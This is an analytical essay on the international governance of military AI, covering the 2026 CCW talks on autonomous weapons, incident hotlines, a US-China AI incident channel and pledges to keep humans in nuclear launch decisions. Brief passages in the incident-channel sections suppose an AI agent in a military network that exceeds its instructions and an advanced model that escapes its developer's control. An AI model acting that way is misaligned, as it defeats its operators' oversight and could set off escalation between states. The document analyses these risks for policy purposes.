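*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the last two nights. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account describes the successive drafts in enough detail to show what each side gave up. Schialer's plan had the support of a clear majority early in the week, but by Thursday evening delegations had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".

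On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. Treaty supporters then retreated, first to an instrument that would mix binding and voluntary provisions, with a "presumption" that it would become a protocol, and then to one without that presumption. Under the text at about two in the morning, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions, and both were gone by half past three.

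Under the final document, the GGE must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", again without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to set out how international humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement that law. The group must also consider whether the law needs further development, and recommend in 2028 whether the parties should adopt the result of its work as a binding protocol. Because the group adopts its reports by consensus, any party can block that recommendation.

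Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty. The 2021 mandate already used the verb "elaborate", but the group is now to elaborate an instrument rather than possible measures. The conference also formally endorsed the September elements, so the group does not have to start again in March 2027.

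Løvold writes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. That is mostly right about legal force but less so about the timetable. The United States wanted states to commit now to a non-binding text and to take until 2031 to finish the work, and it got neither. Its opponents gave up far more, because they wanted a protocol and the decision does not commit states to one.

### Where the main states stand

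| State or group | Position |
|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law is enough; refused the word "negotiate" |
| United States | Voluntary instrument, which states could revise easily and apply without waiting for ratification |
| Israel | Opposes binding rules |
| China | Abstained in the October vote; has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using a very narrow class of weapons |
| India | Has called a treaty premature, and voted against the Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023; not among the five opponents in 2026 |
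| Seven-state group | Binding protocol after one year of negotiation |
| France | A document with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | An "international instrument", not necessarily binding |
| Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye | Resisted binding rules, according to the two EU diplomats |

Russia and the United States voted the same way in October but behaved differently in Geneva. The United States proposed a programme of work leading to a final product and objected to Russia's conditions on observers. Russia offered no comparable plan, and there were rumours among delegates that its head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

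China's position is harder to determine. Like a two-tier proposal, it separates unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, but almost no weapons fall into its unacceptable category. China has little to lose by abstaining while Russia and the United States block agreement. We would learn more about its position if those two ever stopped.

Japan explained its caution in a 2024 submission to the UN, which 日本時事新聞 summarises. It had no intention of developing lethal weapons that operate without human involvement, but it preferred "effective rules" to binding ones. It thought rules would work only if the states with advanced technology took part. A protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would bind Japan but not these neighbours. That argument deserves weight, although accepting it also gives those neighbours a say over what Japan may promise.

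### The consensus rule or the military powers?

Campaigners tend to blame the CCW's consensus rule. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who writes that consensus has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". A single state can then demand major concessions in return for its agreement. The other explanation is that the major military powers want these weapons and would refuse to limit them under any voting rule.

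The dispute over the EU is good evidence that the consensus rule itself causes harm. On 12 and 13 November, just before the review conference, Russia made the same demand at two annual CCW meetings on mines, booby traps and explosive remnants of war. Both ended without an agenda, though neither threatened a Russian drone programme. In 2025 the CCW's annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. A majority vote could have settled such disputes quickly.

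Still, CCW parties have agreed on treaties under the same rule. They banned blinding lasers in 1995 and adopted their most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. The major powers accepted these limits, which required them to give up little, so the consensus rule cannot fully explain what happened in 2026.

Two treaties negotiated elsewhere help to distinguish the effect of the consensus rule from that of objections to a treaty's substance. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets conditions for exporting conventional weapons. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. China joined in 2020, and most of the large European exporters have also joined, though Russia has stayed out and the United States signed without ratifying. The consensus rule had been a real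 obstacle, and removing it led to a treaty that several major exporters joined. In 2017, by contrast, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it because those states objected to its substance.

Autonomous weapons look closer to the nuclear case. Two of the five states that voted no in October are among the world's largest arms producers, and a third, Israel, is a leading maker of military drones. Treaty supporters would probably have won a negotiating mandate in November under majority voting, but that would not have given the Pentagon or the Russian defence ministry a reason to accept the result.

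The comparison is inexact, partly because the nuclear-armed states were few and had relied on their weapons for decades, while armies are still working out what autonomous weapons are for. France and Germany are also less firmly opposed to binding rules than the nuclear powers were. Under the consensus rule, governments in the middle never have to choose a side, so it is unclear how many would follow a majority.

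### A treaty outside the CCW

After the conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to look elsewhere. Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, had already urged Norway to prepare a "parallel process" like those that led to the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Treaty supporters start from a stronger position than the mine campaign did. Only 14 states backed a total ban on mines at the 1995 CCW conference, while 98 now support binding rules on autonomous weapons or are open to them.

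Such a treaty might have some effect even if the main producers stayed out, as the mine ban did on states that had not joined. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that the United States, which was not a member, would stop using anti-personnel mines except on the Korean peninsula. But that restraint was easy to undo. In 2024 the Biden administration sent such mines to Ukraine, which was a member of the treaty.

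A treaty on autonomous weapons would lack several of the mine ban's advantages. Members of the mine ban destroyed their mines, and other states could count how many were destroyed. Autonomous software has no comparable stockpile to destroy, and a member could load a forbidden targeting mode in an emergency. Mines were also a settled technology when armies were deciding whether to keep them, whereas autonomous weapons are improving quickly, so states outside a treaty would gain a growing advantage.

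States with powerful rivals would also have reason not to join the treaty. In the drone game described earlier, a state that holds back while its rival deploys gets the worst result. A government facing Russia or China would be in that position if it signed and its rival did not. The first members would therefore tend to be states that gave up little by joining, and the treaty would have the least effect where a large war is most likely.

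A treaty could still affect producers through their customers and suppliers. Members could refuse to buy forbidden weapons, sell parts for them or let them cross their territory. A company that hoped to sell the same robotic gun to 90 countries would have a reason to build a version that cannot select people as targets. Members could also deny forbidden weapons to armed groups and smaller armies. None of this would stop the United States, Russia or China from equipping their own forces with them.

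Supporters can work both in the CCW and in a separate forum, as they did with mines. A 1996 CCW protocol tightened the rules on marking and detecting mines, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all joined it. The Mine Ban Treaty a year later went much further, but fewer of the states that mattered most joined it. The equivalent for autonomous weapons would be a modest CCW text on command, duration and area that the large powers might accept in 2028, and a separate treaty that banned targeting people.

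That second treaty would depend heavily on Germany, France, Britain, Japan and South Korea, which make advanced weapons and have not backed the seven states' plan for a protocol. If several of them signed, their arms companies would have to design guns and drones that cannot select people as targets, and the United States would have to account for that restriction when planning joint operations with them. If they all stayed out, most of the treaty's members would be states without such weapons.

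## Confidence-building measures and political declarations

A confidence-building measure gives a rival information without limiting either side's weapons. Suppose a navy tells its neighbour that forty drone boats will exercise near a strait on Thursday. The boats could still attack, but the neighbour now has a harmless explanation for what its radar shows. It can also check part of that explanation, because boats that arrive on Wednesday or leave the announced area don't match the notice.

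Confidence-building measures can prevent only wars that would start by mistake. A government that has decided to attack can also send reassuring notices. Russia called its troop build-up in Belarus in February 2022 an exercise, then invaded Ukraine from there days after the exercise was due to end.

### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Nikita Khrushchev's first settlement offer took about half a day to reach John F. Kennedy. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent coded cables through Western Union, whose messenger collected them by bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. They used a teleprinter rather than a telephone because written text gives translators exact wording and leaders time to think.

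The hotline's first serious test was the Six-Day War of June 1967, when the two governments exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, off Sinai, and American carrier planes headed towards it. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders could otherwise have mistaken them for the start of an American intervention. Two days later Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

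The hotline could also carry false information. In December 1979 Jimmy Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had invited the troops, and Carter publicly dismissed the answer as false. Nobody can show that the hotline prevented a war. The *Liberty* message is the best evidence that it helped, because Johnson truthfully explained something the Soviets could see but might have misread.

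In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, aimed guns at each other and sometimes collided. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement required captains to keep well clear of each other, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by pointing weapons at the other side's ships. Each side also had to give a few days' notice of dangerous activities on the high seas. The Soviets had wanted a minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused, so the agreement didn't set one. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints.

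Sean Lynn-Jones (1985), in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*, found that serious naval incidents between the United States and the Soviet Union became less common after the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Relations between the two countries were also improving in 1972, so the agreement may not be the only cause. Its record during periods of tension is more persuasive. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, about 150 American and Soviet naval vessels were in the Mediterranean, and they mostly followed the agreement's rules. The two navies also continued their annual meetings under the agreement in the early 1980s, when the two militaries had few other contacts.

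In February 1988, however, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that were asserting a right of passage through Soviet waters in the Black Sea. An agreement meant to prevent accidents could do little to stop intentional collisions.

### Versions for AI

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. They and other researchers have also suggested marking autonomous craft and exchanging methods for testing military AI.

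| Measure | What a rival would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of incidents | Whether anyone ordered a dangerous act | A guilty government can send the same message |
| Rules for encounters between uncrewed vehicles | How a machine will react when a ship approaches | The rival can exploit predictable behaviour |
| Marks or signals on autonomous systems | That software may be choosing the craft's movements | Marks are easy to fake or ignore |
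| Exchange of testing practices | How carefully the other side checks its systems | The methods may help a rival build better weapons |

Existing rules don't fit uncrewed vessels well. The 1972 agreement defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and crew, so a boat with neither doesn't clearly qualify. New rules could require the software to take precise actions, such as turning away whenever another vessel comes within 500 metres. That would make collisions less likely, but a hostile captain could then use a fishing trawler to force the boat off its course. Navies would therefore want their boats to be somewhat unpredictable, which would make the rules less useful.

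Marks have a different problem, which is that even a clear one may not protect the vehicle carrying it. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater drone out of the water off the Philippines, and China returned it five days later. Chinese officials said the navy had picked up an unidentified device to protect passing ships. American officials said the drone carried a label identifying it as US property. If they were right, the label did not prevent the seizure. A mark showing that a boat is autonomous might still help a captain who wants to avoid trouble and would then know not to expect an answer by radio.

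Losing a machine may also be less likely to cause escalation than losing a crew. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing people would have been disproportionate. This is one reason to think that incidents between two uncrewed vehicles will be easier to contain, but it does not apply when an uncrewed vehicle hits a crewed ship.

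### An uncrewed boat rams a ship

Suppose an American uncrewed patrol boat in the South China Sea rams a Chinese coastguard ship and injures three sailors. A second boat of the same type is two kilometres away and approaching at 30 knots, so the Chinese captain has a little over two minutes to decide whether to shoot at it.

A message between capitals is unlikely to reach the captain in time. The operators need to call the ship directly, on a radio channel its crew already monitors, and say that they have lost control of one boat and are stopping the other. The two sides would need to agree on the wording beforehand, because two minutes is too short to find an interpreter.

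The governments have more time, perhaps a few hours before Chinese leaders decide how to respond and video of the collision spreads. In their message, the Americans should identify the boat, the time and the place, and explain whether anyone ordered the manoeuvre, what the operators have done to stop other boats with the same software, and when they will send the next message. An offer to help the injured would also give the Chinese side something to accept or refuse. If the Americans don't know the cause, they should admit it, because a confident explanation that proved false would make later messages harder to believe.

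Governments have damaged their credibility in this way before. In May 1960 the United States said that a missing U-2 spy plane had strayed while studying the weather, but Khrushchev then revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot alive. In February 2023 China similarly said that a balloon over the United States was a civilian weather airship blown off course. Washington rejected the explanation and called it a spy balloon. American officials later said that wind may indeed have pushed it off its planned route, so the Chinese account may have been partly true.

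A small calculation shows why words do little on their own. Suppose officials in Beijing initially put the probability that the ramming was deliberate at 40%. An innocent American government would always report an accident, while a guilty one would do so 80% of the time. After the message, the probability of a deliberate attack is

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 35%.

The message has barely changed their view. Now suppose the United States also recalls every boat of that type from the area. If 90% of innocent governments would send the message and recall the boats, but only 20% of guilty ones would, the probability falls to

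(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 13%.

These numbers are invented, but they show that a message is persuasive when the sender also does something a guilty government would be reluctant to do. Withdrawing the boats gives up the advantage an attacker would want. Releasing a sealed log like the one described earlier would help in a similar way.

### An AI agent enters a military network

An AI agent in a military network would leave the US and Chinese governments less time and weaker evidence for interpreting an incident. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes scenarios that two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published in September 2026. In the scenario from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, a defensive AI automatically responds to suspicious activity. The other country mistakes the response for an attack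 and retaliates before anyone understands what happened.

An autonomous system could start a cyberattack because it malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or came under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell which had happened. Melanie Sisson of Brookings therefore wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled attacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed explicitly prohibiting autonomous attacks of this kind, protecting energy, finance and healthcare, and setting up a military hotline for AI incidents. Through the hotline, one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

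To be useful, that message would have to tell the defenders which accounts and machines the agent used, what its operators had told it to do, and whether copies are still running. Without this information, they can't find the agent or check the claim that it has stopped. But the same information would reveal the flaw that let the agent in, which the sender might want to use again. If the agent was on an authorised spying mission and entered a more sensitive system by mistake, the sender would also have to admit to spying. Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspections applies here too, since the evidence that would reassure a rival can be too valuable to share.

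Speed is an even bigger problem in this case, because two automated defences could exchange several rounds of attacks before an official had opened the first alert. A hotline could still influence what the governments order next, such as whether they strike back outside the network. But stopping the automatic exchange itself would require a rule made in advance. For example, governments could let defensive software block and isolate an intruder but require a person to approve any counterattack. Such a rule would be more than a confidence-building measure, because each side would give up its fastest form of retaliation.

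Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. A shared definition would help with incidents too. If one government thinks a person watching ten thousand automated actions is in control, the other will learn little from its assurance that "a human was in control."

### The US–China channel of September 2026

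On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) quotes him as saying the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American side kept its export controls on chips out of the proposal. This avoided a dispute that could easily have ended the talks.

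Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the countries' first dialogue on AI under their mechanism for economic and trade consultations. Trump and Xi Jinping then met at the White House on 24 September. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to continue their dialogue on AI, prevent its misuse and keep it under human control.

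The American text of the agreement, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost the same but schedules the exchange "in November 2026" and refers to AI instead of super intelligence, although the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the latter term. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains.

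Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to report. The most detailed public list of open questions comes from 玉渊谭天, a social-media account of China's state broadcaster, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The account asks what counts as a major risk, which behaviour by a model amounts to a serious loss of control, how quickly a government must report an incident and what information it must share. It also calls for consequences for a government that fails to report. Such consequences would make the channel more than a voluntary measure, and nothing in the American text suggests that Washington would accept them.

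Even the kind of AI the channel covers is uncertain. Bessent has since spoken mainly about advanced models, and said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries planned to exchange practices for testing them before release. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. A channel for advanced models would clearly cover a model that escapes its developer's control, but it might not cover a patrol boat that rams a coastguard ship, especially if the boat's navigation software is fairly simple.

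The boat may fit better under a separate military arrangement. The Chinese text adds that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If officials keep the arrangements separate, they will need to decide who handles an incident that falls under both. Finance and trade officials led the AI talks, and they don't command ships or run military networks. If an AI agent entered a military network, each group of officials could wait for the other to make the call.

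The channel was still being set up in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state outlet's report on Bessent's speech, describes the two governments as "establishing" it. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

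It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. EconoTimes reported that it was due on 17 November, but on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed it as scheduled for that month. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that it had happened. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, and Bessent afterwards described an understanding about human involvement in military decisions. But a leaders' meeting is a poor substitute for the working-level exchange, where officials could have settled what counts as an incident and who answers when the other side calls.

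### Declarations, summits and resolutions

Political declarations are meant to influence a much larger group of governments. The United States presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version with its first endorsers that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

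States that endorse the declaration agree to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and train the people who operate it. They should also test systems for clearly defined uses and be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not forbid any weapon. It required little change at the Pentagon, which already had similar policies, but it could matter more to a small army that is buying its first AI system and has no policy.

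The REAIM summits address many of the same issues with more governments taking part. The first, in The Hague in February 2023, produced a general call for responsible military use of AI that both the United States and China endorsed. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more practical "Blueprint for Action". The third met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its declaration, and that the United States and China both declined. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine.

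| Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| REAIM declaration, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

Support has held up better in the UN General Assembly. In December 2024 it adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea had introduced. The vote was 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed and 5 abstentions. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI and asks the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and others. Unlike the resolutions on autonomous weapons, it covers military AI in general and does not call for negotiations. A second resolution, also passed by a large majority,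 in 2025, arranged informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026.

A vote for such a resolution is weak evidence of a government's willingness to accept limits. The resolution mostly keeps the subject on the UN's agenda and gives smaller states a place to discuss uses of military AI that the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons leave out. It can also lead governments to state their positions publicly. At a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, warned that military AI could cause miscalculation and escalation, and said that weapons should stay under human control, according to AsiaOne's report on the September proposals.

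### Why these steps should be easier

As the sea drone example showed, confidence-building measures avoid most of the obstacles to a general limit. States keep their weapons and need no inspectors, and two of them are enough to begin. The parties can start with a few kinds of incident and do not have to define every military use of AI.

In the earlier drone game, both states deploy and get 1 each. Suppose accidental clashes lower each state's payoff by another 0.4 on average, and a working channel would halve that loss. Each state would then gain 0.2 and keep all its drones. A state that stops using the channel mostly hurts itself, so it has little of the temptation to cheat that undermines a drone limit. But the gain is small compared with the 2 points each would gain from a limit both sides kept.

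Lonergan sees a similar mix of motives in the real relationship, where both governments expect large military advantages from AI but also worry about its role in decisions on nuclear use. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could worsen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. A government can believe this and still want to win the competition, and a channel for communicating about incidents is compatible with both.

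The summit in A Coruña complicates this argument, because governments may refuse to sign a declaration even when it demands little of them. The declaration there was not binding and required no inspections, yet 50 of the 85 governments present did not sign. The American administration was among those that declined, but it agreed to a channel with China seven months later, so it wasn't opposed to every voluntary commitment on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, may have given part of the explanation in September when he warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A government that objects to international rule-making may refuse even a non-binding declaration because it might lead to international rules, yet accept a bilateral channel that it can control.

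### Calls that nobody answers

Past US–China crises give a stronger reason for doubt. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and the fighter's pilot died. The American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

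Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, attributes much of this to how the Chinese system makes decisions. Junior officers have little authority to respond, and nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the leadership has settled on a position, which "may take days if not longer". If that is right, a faster telephone line won't help. The governments would do better to agree on a standard first message that a duty officer may send without permission. It could confirm that the alert had arrived and an investigation had begun, and give the time of the next message.

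Other Chinese refusals look more deliberate. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled a regular meeting on safety at sea and talks between US and Chinese military commanders. They resumed only after Joe Biden and Xi met in November 2023. The Soviet Union had kept up its annual naval meetings with the United States even when relations were worse. China evidently thought the United States wanted the meetings and that it could punish the United States by cancelling them.

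Chinese officials and experts have often compared such measures to a seat belt for a speeding driver. American ships and planes patrol close to China's coast, and they argue that if a hotline makes those patrols safer, the United States may conduct more of them. In their view, China gives something up by answering the hotline, because the risk of an accident helps deter the patrols. The Soviet navy had less reason to think this way, since by 1972 it was operating far from home and wanted safety for its own ships too.

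The AI channel may do better if both governments fear the same incidents. An advanced model that escaped its developers could threaten both China and the United States, whichever country built it, so neither would gain much from ignoring a warning about it. An American drone boat near China's coast raises the old problem again, because China could refuse to discuss how the boat should behave and insist that it shouldn't be there.

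### When governments change their minds

Political declarations are also easy to abandon. Under Biden, the United States wrote the Political Declaration in 2023 and endorsed the Seoul document in 2024, but under Trump it declined to sign the A Coruña document. Support can disappear even without a change of government. China, with Xi in power throughout, endorsed the first REAIM document but neither of the next two.

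The Incidents at Sea Agreement lasted much longer, under leaders who disagreed about nearly everything else. It was binding, but no court could have enforced it, and its regular meetings probably mattered more than its legal force. They gave naval officers on both sides a routine and a personal interest in keeping the agreement. The September agreement has some chance of developing the same way. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last. But until officials have a meeting schedule and someone to staff the channel, the agreement will depend heavily on relations between Trump and Xi.

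### Do they replace binding rules?

A more serious objection, from campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons, is that non-binding commitments let governments appear responsible while they block binding ones. The American push for a non-binding instrument in Geneva supports this objection. A government can more easily argue that a treaty is unnecessary if it can point to its own declaration.

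Yet the United States probably wouldn't have signed a treaty even without the Political Declaration. The Trump administration declined to sign even the voluntary text in A Coruña, and Russia opposed binding rules without endorsing any of the softer documents, so neither government needed a substitute in order to refuse a treaty.

The objection is stronger for countries in the middle. South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit and helped introduce the General Assembly resolution, but according to the two EU diplomats it also resisted binding rules in November. Britain signed in A Coruña and, by the same account, took a similar position in Geneva. These governments might feel more pressure to support a treaty if they had no softer way to show concern. But the threat from North Korea is reason enough for South Korea to resist a ban, whether or not it hosts summits. Germany and France also signed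 in A Coruña and are more open to a formal instrument on autonomous weapons, so joining voluntary efforts doesn't reliably predict opposition to binding rules.

The two kinds of agreement also address different problems. A treaty banning autonomous weapons from targeting people would not help a captain who has two minutes to decide whether to fire on an approaching boat, and a soldier trying to surrender to a drone would get no protection from an incident channel. If a government offers the channel as its answer to the second problem, critics can fairly object without opposing the channel itself.

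## Nuclear launch: the pledge that humans decide

Several nuclear-armed states have promised that a human will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The promise is a political declaration, as easy to abandon as the others, but it covers only one act. It would rule out nuclear automaticity, in which a machine can trigger nuclear use without a human deciding at that moment.

Some existing practices resemble automated launch but leave the decision to a person. Under launch on warning, a state orders retaliation when its sensors indicate incoming missiles, before any land. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and once officers have checked the warning, a president may have ten minutes or less to decide. Delegation gives the decision to another person. In the late 1950s Dwight Eisenhower authorised certain commanders in advance to use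 nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach the president. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine captains what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Software that analyses warning data might indicate that missiles are almost certainly on their way, but it cannot launch any in reply.

| Arrangement | What starts the launch | Does a human decide at that moment? |
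|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | A leader's order after sensors report an attack | Yes, within minutes |
| Delegated authority | An officer's order under earlier instructions | Yes, but not the leader |
| AI analysis of warnings | A leader's order, after reading the software's assessment | Yes |
| Launch unless cancelled | A timer that runs out | Only if someone stops it |
| Fully automatic retaliation | Sensors that register nuclear explosions | No |

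The fourth arrangement is hypothetical, but it shows how a government could keep a human in the system without anyone deciding to launch.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to building an automatic system. By the early 1980s its leaders feared that the United States could kill them before they ordered retaliation. American submarines could fire from nearby seas, and in late 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes. Soviet engineers designed the Perimeter system to deliver a launch order even if everyone authorized to give one was dead. It entered service in January 1985.

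The best public accounts come from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear communications, and from David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on Yarynich and other insiders. In a crisis, the leadership could switch the system on. A small crew in a deep bunker would then watch for a loss of contact with the high command and for evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, from sensors measuring light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure. If both conditions held, the crew would launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets flew across the country, they would transmit launch orders to missiles whose crews might be dead. In a test in November 1984, a command rocket in flight successfully ordered a heavy missile at another base to launch.

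Hoffman reports that the Soviets considered a version of Perimeter without a crew but decided against it, so a human remained in the system. Other former officials have described a more automatic system, and no outsider has inspected Perimeter. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that it was still on duty. Russia has not disclosed how it has changed the system since, or whether any part of it uses AI.

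Even if Perimeter always had a crew, the crew had little to decide. Its members would have been cut off from their superiors, and sensors would have completed most of their checklist. They might have refused to launch, but the system was meant to ensure that somebody would. The leaders made most of the judgement earlier, when they switched Perimeter on without knowing whether an attack would come.

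Yarynich nevertheless thought that Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Without it, the leader might feel forced to launch before the missiles landed. That is a serious argument for a back-up, but the back-up need not be automatic, because submarines that can survive an attack give a leader the same reason to wait.

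### What Petrov added

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

Petrov reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also didn't fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars showed nothing, although real missiles would not yet have come within their range. He later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. Investigators found that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of missile engines.

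Petrov relied on his knowledge of what an attack would probably look like, which was not in the satellite data. Engineers could have written a rule that five missiles are too few to be a real attack, but only if they had thought of it beforehand. People can also check a warning against whatever else they know.

Even an imperfect human check is valuable when real attacks are much rarer than false alarms. Suppose a warning system produces a false alarm every ten years on average. A machine that launched at every alarm would start a war by mistake about once a decade. If officers caught 99% of false alarms, that would fall to about once every thousand years. They might also dismiss a real attack, but a state with surviving submarines could still retaliate after the first explosions.

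The episode is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Petrov had no launch authority, and the generals and political leaders above him might also have rejected the warning. He believed that colleagues with purely military training would have passed it on as real, so the outcome may have depended on who was working that night. The historical record is also biased toward cases where officers judged correctly, because a wrongly confirmed alarm could have led to a nuclear war that left few people to study it.

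Petrov's judgement also came before any decision to launch. If software had replaced him, Soviet leaders would still have decided whether to fire, but with a report of five incoming missiles in front of them. A pledge that covers only the final decision would not have required a human in his role.

### What governments have promised

American, British and French promises cover more than the final decision. The *Nuclear Posture Review* of October 2022 committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end nuclear use. This would plausibly cover Petrov's job, since checking a satellite warning informs such a decision. Britain had said in June 2022 that it would maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, whatever use it made of AI. The three governments then adopted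 common wording close to the American text in a joint paper for that year's Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference.

The United States tried to get other states to make the same commitment. It put nearly the same sentence in the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it from the version that other states endorsed that November. The sentence reappeared in the Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action in 2024, which China did not endorse. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to make statements like the American, British and French ones.

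China agreed to a narrower version six months later, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. Their statement refers to the decision to use nuclear weapons but omits the actions that inform that decision or carry it out. It would therefore allow either country to automate the assessment of warnings, as long as a person made the final choice.

The September 2026 meeting set up the channel for "super intelligence" (SI) incidents. Its readouts are less specific about nuclear weapons, although Lonergan notes that the Chinese one echoes the 2024 statement.

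| Date | Government | Wording | What humans must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | A human "in the loop" for "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | The decision and the steps around it |
| June 2022 | Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | The weapons, at all times |
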